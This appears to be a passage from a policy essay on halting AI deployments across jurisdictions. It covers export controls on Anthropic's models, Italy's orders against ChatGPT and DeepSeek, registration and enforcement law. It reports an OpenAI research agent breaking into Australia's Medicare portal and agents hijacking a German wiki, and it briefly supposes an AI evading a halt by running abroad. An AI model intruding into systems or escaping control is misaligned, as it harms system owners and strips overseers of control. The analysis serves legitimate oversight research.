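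Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough, because the export rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it. The rules also let companies share the machine-readable version of a program with foreigners in the United States, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it.

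How far a halt spreads depends partly on the legal theory behind it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Only the broadest reading, that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export, required Anthropic to separate its foreign customers from the rest.

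Four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

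### How access returned

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable stayed unavailable until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after withdrawing it.

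The list avoided the sorting problem because it went by organisation instead of individual nationality. Anthropic could tell which organisation an account belonged to, even if it did not know each employee's nationality. A Brazilian engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos again, but an American freelancer could not. The list restored access for some essential users, but it took two weeks to arrive, so a regulator would need to have one ready before a fast-moving emergency.

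### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. EU data protection law allows an authority to restrict or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and it would have lapsed unless the full board confirmed it within a month.

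Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had no special power over AI and did not order OpenAI to switch off a model. But ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing it, so in practice OpenAI had to keep people in Italy from reaching the service, as Il Foglio (2023) noted. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

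This is geoblocking, which means refusing a service to users whose connection appears to come from a given country. Commercial databases match network addresses to countries, so OpenAI could apply the order without checking anyone's identity documents. An Italian living in Berlin could still use ChatGPT, but a German on holiday in Rome could not, unless her connection appeared to come from Germany.

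OpenAI's halt stayed mostly in Italy, while Anthropic's spread worldwide. OpenAI could automatically estimate a user's location, but Anthropic had no such estimate of nationality. Both orders took effect immediately, so a lack of time does not explain the difference.

The Italian block was easy to get round. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user seem to be in another country by sending their traffic through a server there. Tor, a free anonymity network, can do the same. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used trends in other countries to estimate how much Italians would have used these tools without the ban. Searches for VPNs rose above that estimate. The number of people connecting through Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, also rose above it and stayed high after the first working day. Ordinary Tor connections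 rose only slightly.

These figures measure attempts better than successes. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and fell back afterwards, but could not identify which individuals reached ChatGPT. It estimated that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. That suggests the block inconvenienced people, even if some soon found a way round it.

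The order also left similar AI running in Italy. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, was still available there, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). A regulator trying to stop a dangerous model, rather than one company's handling of personal data, would have had to find every product built on that model.

Italy set terms for the service's return sooner than the United States did. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), issued twelve days after the original order, gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of its conditions. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and establish a legal basis for that training. It also had to ask users their age when the service reopened, and could introduce stricter age checks later. OpenAI restored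 access in late April. The investigation continued, and the authority issued its decision in November 2024.

OpenAI knew what it had to do to return, but Anthropic had to negotiate the terms for lifting the controls in almost daily meetings, although Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence.

### What a provider must know about its users

To confine a halt, a provider needs information that matches the order's connecting factor, such as the user's location or nationality.

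| What the provider checks | Where it works well | Where it fails | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection address | Locating most ordinary users | VPNs, roaming phones and company networks | Low, because providers already see it |
| Billing country | Paying customers with one office | Free users, and firms that pay centrally for staff in many countries | Moderate |
| Verified identity | Establishing nationality or residence status | Borrowed or forged documents; doesn't show where the person is | High |
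| Server region | Finding instances that run in a country | Says nothing about where the users are | Very low |
| Registration number | Finding the responsible operator | Unregistered instances; says nothing about where the users are | Low, if it identifies only the operator |

A provider can combine several kinds of evidence about a user's location, but they may conflict. Someone who pays with a Belgian card might connect from France through a company network in Ireland. The regulator should decide beforehand which fact counts. Otherwise a provider facing heavy penalties will probably cut off anyone who might be covered. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, so Anthropic had little reason to take chances with doubtful accounts.

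Business customers are harder to sort, because the provider often doesn't know who their users are. When the insurer's claims agents call an AI company's model, the company sees requests from a server in Dublin, although the claimants may be in Spain or France. To apply an order based on users' location, the insurer would have to sort the claimants itself or send the AI company information about each one. An order based on nationality would be even harder to apply, since most insurers have no reason to record every claimant's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of AI users.

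Verifying users' identities looks like the obvious way to confine a halt to one jurisdiction, and Anthropic was already preparing to do so. On 8 June, four days before the order, it published a policy that would let it ask users to confirm their age or identity, according to PPC Land. Gizmodo reported speculation that the company might reopen Fable to people who could prove US citizenship, but an Anthropic employee said the policy had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. The checks did not start until 8 July. They cover only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so they would not have identified the people behind business and developer accounts, where many agents run.

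Such checks carry serious risks to privacy. Anthropic's checks can include a scan of the user's face, which the user cannot replace like a password if it is stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mentions a security incident that left about 2,500 files accessible at Persona, an identity-checking company. Collecting documents from hundreds of millions of people in case a government orders a halt by nationality seems hard to justify.

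Commerce has since chosen a factor that is easier to check. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. The rule starts at computing power equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so it concerns large customers rather than individual chatbot users. Corporate ownership can be opaque too, but a data centre has far fewer such customers than Anthropic has users, and it can investigate them before they start. The rule also removed an earlier control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce had already said it would not enforce that control.

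### Why a halt by registration affects users abroad

An order based on registration does not require the provider or deployer to sort users by location, only to stop the instances listed on the register. But those instances may serve people anywhere.

Suppose the insurer has registered its claims deployment in Ireland. Of its 2,000 claims a day, 1,200 come from Ireland, 500 from France and 300 from Spain. If the Irish regulator suspends that registration, the agents stop handling claims from all three countries. The French and Spanish regulators have no say, even though they may want the agents to keep running. A rival insurer with a deployment registered in Spain can still handle Irish claims.

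The effect abroad would be much larger if a major AI company registered its whole service in one country, because that country's regulator could then cut off the company's users worldwide. Other governments would probably object and require the company to register with them as well. If the company registered the same deployment in twenty countries, any one of the twenty regulators could stop it everywhere, unless the law limited each suspension to users or servers in the regulator's own country. The company would then again have to sort its users or servers by country.

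### Dividing the service in advance

The insurer could avoid much of this by splitting its deployment into separate Irish, French and Spanish services before an emergency, each with its own register entry, customer accounts, credentials and servers. An Irish suspension would then stop 1,200 claims a day without affecting the other 800.

This only works if the parts are truly separate. If all three services used credentials issued under the Irish entry, suspending it would stop all of them. Many systems also move work automatically to another server when one fails. If the French service took over the Irish claims a minute after the halt, the insurer would unintentionally undo the regulator's order. To prevent this, it would have to turn off automatic transfer for halts but keep it for ordinary faults.

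Separation costs money because each service needs its own spare capacity. It can also make the agents less useful. A fraudster who submits the same invoice in Dublin and Madrid is easier to catch if one agent can see both claims. Smaller companies might decide that serving another country is no longer worth the trouble.

Under an order based on nationality, the provider would have to divide users by verified status. Suppose a service has 10 million users and an order allows 4 million of them to continue. If the provider has verified nobody, it has to cut off all 10 million to be safe. If it has already verified 1 million of the permitted users, they can stay, but the other 3 million lose access until they prove their status. Anthropic could have kept some customers connected that night in June if it had verified even a small group of users.

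Confining a halt to one jurisdiction isn't always desirable. If the French and Irish services use the same faulty model, stopping only the Irish one leaves claimants in France exposed to the fault. Confining the halt is more useful when the danger is local, such as an attack on Irish payment systems, or when each government is entitled to make its own decision.

The ability to confine a halt could tempt governments to order more of them. The June order disrupted American businesses, and American security experts and members of Congress quickly demanded explanations. An order that cut off only foreigners would probably have met less resistance in Washington.

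### From one provider to many

Anthropic withdrew Fable less than five hours after the letter arrived. That speed is encouraging for a regulator, but Anthropic ran the model itself and had been talking to officials all day. If a halt depended on thousands of independent deployers, each would have to receive an order, understand it and find somebody able to carry it out late on a Friday. Neither this case nor ChatGPT's tested such a halt, because OpenAI also controlled its model centrally.

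Users in both cases had alternatives. Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to another company's, and developers in Italy still had Copilot. A halt of every provider would remove these alternatives, so the Italian figures may underestimate how many people would try to evade it. A VPN would not restart an instance halted because of where it was registered, but it could help a user reach a different one abroad.

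Sorting errors would also accumulate, because an AI agent often relies on several companies. Suppose a Spanish travel agent's software uses five services, and during an Irish halt each one independently has a 2% chance of mistaking it for Irish. The chance that at least one service cuts it off is almost 10%. The software might then book a flight but not the hotel, although the order was never meant to affect Spain. A shared rule for doubtful accounts would make the five services more consistent, but if the rule misclassified the software, all five would cut it off.

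## Enforcing a halt on instances that run or act abroad

A halt order can also stop less than a regulator wants. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive within hours, but it is an American company, and American courts could have punished it for refusing. If the company and its servers are abroad, a regulator may have no way to enforce the same order.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates the power to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to enforce it (enforcement jurisdiction). A country may often make rules about conduct abroad, particularly if the conduct causes harm at home or the person responsible is a citizen. The EU used this power when it applied the AI Act to foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the Union. But a country normally cannot enforce its rules inside another country, for example by seizing a server,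 arresting a director or collecting a fine, unless that country consents.

The classic illustration is a 1927 case about a collision on the high seas between the French steamer Lotus and a Turkish ship, in which eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice found that international law didn't forbid this. But Turkey could arrest him only because the Lotus had sailed on to Constantinople. If the ship had gone straight back to France, the same Turkish law would have applied to him, but Turkey couldn't have arrested him there.

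Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a company with no money or staff in Europe can ignore European fines for a long time. Clearview AI, an American company, sells face recognition built on photos from the internet. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no place of business in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

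### One agent in four countries

Suppose a debt-collection firm in country A registers an AI agent there. The agent uses a model from a provider in country B and runs on rented servers in country C. It phones and emails borrowers in countries A and D, and can charge their saved bank cards. One night a faulty update makes it treat old, settled debts in D as unpaid. By morning it is phoning 600 people an hour in D and has started charging their cards.

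| Country | Connection | What its regulator can enforce | What continues if only that country acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The firm and the register | An order to the firm to stop the agent; suspension of its credentials | Charges already submitted; if the firm disobeys, all dealings with services that don't check credentials |
| B | The model's provider | An order to cut off the firm's account | Queued emails and charges; everything, if the firm has a backup model |
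| C | The servers | An order to the cloud company to suspend the servers | Charges already submitted; everything, if the firm restarts the agent in another country |
| D | The borrowers harmed | Orders to banks and phone companies to refuse the agent | Emails sent from abroad; all collection in A |

A's regulator has the most complete power because the firm, if it obeys, can stop the agent wherever it runs. But most of the evidence is in D, where borrowers will complain to their banks and their own regulator. A's regulator may see only a local firm collecting debts. If D's regulator asks A's for help in the evening and nobody in A reads the request for eight hours, the agent makes another 4,800 calls.

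C's regulator could probably stop the agent fastest, since a cloud company can suspend a customer in minutes. But the regulator has little reason to act because nobody in C has lost money, and the cloud company may fear a lawsuit from its customer. B's regulator is in a similar position.

Ideally, D's banks would refuse the charges while the cloud company in C suspended the servers and the provider in B closed the account, so that the firm couldn't easily restart the agent elsewhere. None of the four regulators can order all of this alone.

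### Three courts on orders that reach abroad

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for search results and social media posts. EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, wanted Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide and fined it €100,000 when it refused.

In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the European Court of Justice held that when a person has the right to have links removed from search results, Google has to remove them only from its versions for EU countries. It must also prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people's data more fully, but found no sign that EU legislators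 had chosen to go that far. They had created a procedure for authorities in the EU to decide jointly how to balance privacy against the public's interest in information, but no comparable procedure for countries outside it. The court added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national authority may still order it after weighing the rights involved.

Canada's Supreme Court had upheld a worldwide order two years earlier. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, sued Datalink over intellectual property in a networking device. Datalink disobeyed court orders, cut its ties with the province and kept selling from an unknown location, according to *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*. So Equustek asked the court to order Google to hide Datalink's websites, although Google was not a party to the lawsuit.

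Google agreed to remove pages from google.ca, but the court found this insufficient, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada grants worldwide injunction* (2017) explains. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order to remove the sites from results everywhere. According to Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect*, it reasoned that a court with authority over a company can control the company's conduct anywhere in the world if the order would not work otherwise. It also reasoned that Google could comply easily and could ask the court to change the order if a problem arose.

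Google then went to a federal court in California, where Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in November 2017, because the order probably conflicted with the American law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, where a judge refused to lift the order in 2018. He reasoned that American law allowed Google to ignore the Canadian order but did not forbid it to comply.

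In 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gave X 24 hours to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing a video of a bishop being stabbed during a sermon in Sydney. X blocked the posts for users with Australian network addresses. Australians with a VPN could still see them, so the commissioner sought an order to hide them from users worldwide.

In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia accepted part of this argument. He agreed that Australia's law applied to conduct abroad and aimed to keep such posts from everyone physically in the country, whatever their network address. But he concluded that worldwide removal went beyond the "reasonable" steps the law required. Requiring it would have let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, which is normally a matter for their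 own governments. Parliament would have had to state clearly that it intended this.

Justice Kennett would have refused the order even if he had read the law differently, because experts on American law agreed that an American court would not enforce it and the video was available on other platforms. He had already granted a temporary order in April, at a hearing where X's lawyer had no formal instructions, and he let it lapse three weeks later. The commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, so his view of the law remains preliminary.

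### What the cases mean for a halt order

If A orders its own debt-collection firm to stop the agent, the order affects people in D but raises few of these problems, because the firm is in A and courts there can punish its directors. This is the strongest legal argument for basing a halt on registration, provided that the register accepts only operators with a real presence in the country.

An order from D to the same firm is much closer to the Australian case. D's legislature should state explicitly that its regulator can order a foreign company to stop an agent, and whether the company must stop it everywhere or only in D. If the law is unclear, a court would probably limit the order to D, especially if the banks and phone companies there could protect borrowers themselves.

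The Canadian reasoning would help D if the firm kept opening new phone lines and payment accounts each time D's companies refused the old ones. D could then argue that only a complete stop would work, as Equustek did about a seller that kept evading orders. But the Canadian order depended on Google, which does business in British Columbia. D would need a company within its reach that could stop the agent, and the cloud company in C may have no connection with D.

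The effect on others also matters. Stopping one firm's agent everywhere would inconvenience that firm and perhaps some borrowers in A who wanted to arrange repayments. Stopping the underlying model everywhere could affect millions of people with no connection to D, and Justice Kennett gave heavy weight to that kind of effect. A judge may still be more willing to stop an agent that is taking money from people than to hide a video, because less freedom of expression is at stake, but no court has yet decided such a case.

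Conflicting laws could be a bigger obstacle to a halt than they were in these three cases. No American law prevented Google or X from obeying. A cloud company might face such a law, since the EU and China already forbid companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. If C had a similar rule for foreign halt orders, the company would break the law in one country whether or not it obeyed.

Worldwide orders also set an example for other governments. If D can stop any agent in the world that breaks its law, a government that considers criticism of its president a security threat can do the same.

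### Pressure on a foreign company

A government that can't reach a foreign company can pressure the people and firms in its territory that the company depends on. Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union before it offers a general-purpose model there. Article 22 sets the same rule for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed that part of the Act to December 2027.

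Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a non-EU provider's representative keeps the technical documents, deals with the authorities, and must resign if the provider breaks the Act. This gives regulators a contact, but a small office in Dublin can't switch off a model in California, and its resignation doesn't stop the model either. The article also exempts most open-weight models, which are the hardest for a provider to control after release.

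Brazil used several forms of pressure on X in 2024. X had refused to block some user accounts and had closed its Brazilian office, so it had no legal representative there. On 30 August a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered internet providers to block the platform. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, and later took about 18 million reais (over $3 million) from them to pay X's fines. X complied by naming a representative and blocking the user accounts, and returned in October.

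X complied because it wanted its roughly 20 million Brazilian users back. The debt-collection firm might also comply if it had a large business in D, or money in a bank there. A fraudster with no assets there would have no such reason to comply.

Payment companies can cut off an operator's income even if nobody can reach the operator. In 2006 the United States banned payments to illegal online gambling businesses, many of them based offshore. PartyGaming, a large company listed in London, left the American market immediately. PokerStars stayed, and in 2011 American prosecutors accused it of disguising gambling payments as purchases from other businesses. The ban therefore worked much better on a company that needed a good reputation with investors than on one willing to take risks. A rule against paying unregistered agents would probably have a similar effect.

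It can be easier for a regulator to reach a cloud company than its servers. If the cloud company in C belongs to a parent in D, D's regulator could order the parent to suspend the debt-collection agent. The United States already uses this approach for evidence through its CLOUD Act, which since 2018 has required American providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A halt is more intrusive because it changes what happens on machines in another country, and C would have good reason to object if it had not agreed beforehand.

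The last resort is network blocking. If a foreign provider's service to people in China breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI lets the national internet regulator tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it. In practice this means blocking, which China can do more thoroughly than most countries because it has filtered foreign internet traffic for decades.

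Blocking prevents people from reaching a foreign service, but the service keeps running. Blocking can also disrupt unrelated services. In September 2024, X briefly became available again in Brazil after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without blocking other sites too. X said the restoration was unintentional, and Cloudflare later separated X's traffic so the block could resume. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses. This disrupted unrelated businesses, while Telegram mostly kept working. AI agents often run in the same large clouds, so blocking them would create the same problem.

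Most blocking lists stop users in a country from connecting to foreign sites, so they would not stop an agent running abroad from connecting to a bank or government website in D. To stop the agent, D would have to filter incoming traffic or get each site to refuse the connection.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, which had forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in 2023, was less successful against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model, and its chatbot had become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the authority asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users'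 data immediately.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but people who already had it could still use it, and the website remained accessible. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers might be false. The authority would have had little reason to do this if the January order had ended DeepSeek's service in Italy.

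The order also did not restrict the model itself. Anyone could download R1's weights, and Microsoft had added the model to its cloud on 29 January. An Italian company could use Microsoft's version without sending data to DeepSeek, much as developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot during the ChatGPT ban.

OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023 because it accepted that European law applied to it and wanted to keep its European business. DeepSeek disputed the jurisdiction of Italy's data protection authority. The authority relied on the same kind of power both times, so the results differed mainly because the companies responded differently.

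### The Medicare portal

A halt order is useless if nobody knows there is anything to stop. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards in its public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of documents the government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got into the Medicare portal around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access afterwards.

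| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
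| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

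No halt power would have helped in June. The agent had finished long before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and Australia didn't know about it, so it had nobody to send an order to. The portal was in Australia, so the government could have disconnected it within hours of a prompt warning. Without one, the flaw stayed open for almost three months, and someone with worse intentions could have found it.

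OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that the company could decide whether to tell the victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' news summary *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

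In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents quickly or not allowing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it a crime for AI developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

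Australia would still have to enforce these rules against companies whose models and managers are mostly in the United States. OpenAI has said it would welcome a reporting duty, and it wants to do business in Australia, so it would probably comply. A developer with no interest in the Australian market might not comply.

Europe already requires such reports from foreign providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki. Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. The AI Act itself only requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the precise deadlines are in the voluntary code of practice. Even two days may be too long to stop an agent, but it would have been much better than 83 days.

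### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the provider in B had published its model's weights instead of running the model itself, and the debt-collection firm had downloaded them to its servers in C. If B's regulator then ordered a recall, the provider could remove the weights from its website and cancel the firm's licence, but neither step would stop the agent, because a downloaded model doesn't need to contact its developer to run. The provider may not even know who has a copy.

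In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. A recall might work on a company that fears being sued, but not on someone who has renamed the file and told no one about it.

Large models are easier to halt than small ones because of the hardware they need. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own such a machine, so most users have to rent one, and C's regulator can order the cloud company to stop it. But developers also release smaller models derived from the large ones, and some of these run on an ordinary laptop and, though less capable, can still send false demands for money.

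An AI system might itself evade a halt by continuing to run where the order has no force, and it could not be fined or imprisoned for doing so.

### Why operators might register somewhere lenient

Shipowners have been able to choose their regulator for about a century. Each ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety rules and inspections. Many countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, although most of the owners are elsewhere. An American company in Virginia runs Liberia's register.

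The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but does not define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other countries could not use this requirement to challenge a ship's registration. A treaty on AI registers that copied the phrase would probably be just as weak. A better treaty would require registrants to have a director, money and a tested contact for halt orders in the country of registration.

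A country that wanted registration fees could promise AI operators quick approval and few halts. The debt-collection firm might move its registration from A to such a country in an afternoon, without moving its staff or servers. Reflagging a ship usually requires surveys and paperwork, so the incentive to shop around could be stronger for AI operators. After the June 2026 directive, a company might also reasonably prefer a country whose government was less likely to shut it down for political reasons.

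Shipping also suggests an answer. Since the 1980s, groups of countries have cooperated to inspect foreign ships in their ports, and an inspector in Rotterdam can detain a dangerous ship whatever flag it flies. The European group publishes how often inspectors detain ships from each register. Ships from registers with bad records get more inspections, so owners have a reason to choose a better register.

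Banks, phone companies and other services could screen AI agents as ports screen ships. They might accept credentials from A immediately, but limit payments from agents registered in countries that had ignored earlier halts. These checks would miss an agent attacking a badly protected website, because it never needs anyone's permission, while a ship must eventually enter a port. Agents could also present false credentials, just as some tankers carrying sanctioned oil have claimed the flags of countries that never registered them. Banks would therefore have to check each credential with the register that supposedly issued it.

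### Getting other countries to act

The EU has a procedure that can extend one member's restriction to all 27. Suppose A and D are both members, and D's authority restricts the debt-collection agent under Article 79 of the AI Act because the agent has broken one of the Act's rules. D must notify the Commission and the other members. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other members must restrict the agent too. If somebody objects, the Commission has up to six months from the notification to decide. If the Commission agrees with D, Article 81(2) requires every member to take appropriate measures, such as having the agent withdrawn from its market. If the Commission disagrees, D must lift its restriction.

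These periods shorten to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act bans outright. Even the shorter periods are too slow for an agent that makes 600 calls an hour, though other members could act on their own in the meantime. The procedure is better suited to keeping a dangerous system from returning through another country. It also doesn't require C to stop the servers if they are outside the Union.

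Countries could go further by agreeing to recognize each other's halts. EU members already do something similar with arrest warrants. A court in one country normally has to carry out a warrant from another, and can refuse only for listed reasons. But these countries largely share a legal system, and the court may still take 60 days to decide. Aviation regulators had worked together on aircraft safety for decades, but each still made its own decision to ground the 737 MAX.

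For AI, a temporary freeze would be easier to accept than full recognition. If D sent C a halt order for an identified deployment, C would have its cloud company suspend the servers for 24 hours and preserve the data. C would then examine the evidence and decide whether to extend the freeze. C could refuse if the agent's conduct would not justify a halt under C's own law. Without this exception, a government could use the system to silence an exiled newspaper that used AI agents to publish.

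The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already provides part of what a cross-border halt would need. It requires each of its roughly 80 member countries to have a contact point that is available day and night. One country can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, before a court has considered whether to hand the data over. The convention does not require anyone to shut down a server, but its contact points could receive halt requests if the members agreed.

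Such an agreement would have to include the countries where operators keep their backups. If the debt-collection firm had servers ready in five countries, it could continue from any one of them. If each country had an independent 90% chance of freezing the servers there within an hour, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.

The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, agreed in September 2026 to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "SI" (super intelligence) instead of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also agreed to a regular dialogue, whose next meeting was due by November.

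The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers it unclear how either government would currently reassure the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, says the important questions are what counts as an incident and who staffs each end of the channel. The September statements specify neither. They also don't oblige anyone to halt agents, so the United States could refuse a Chinese request to do so, and it might lack a clear legal power to grant one.

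The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements omitted this. At the summit, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters beforehand that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

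Most existing treaties and proposals do not address halting AI instances across borders. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, requires each member to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. Each country decides for itself, and none has to enforce another's decision. Perez recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That capacity would be for pausing development, not for halting instances that are already running.

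A worldwide treaty on halts would also give countries a reason to stay out, because those that did could attract operators who wanted to avoid halts. A smaller agreement among the countries with the most AI data centres seems more achievable. It would cover most of the machines that can run the largest models, and members could make their cloud companies refuse customers who had moved abroad to escape a halt. Small open-weight models could still run almost anywhere, so D would have to depend on its own banks, phone companies and websites to keep those models out.
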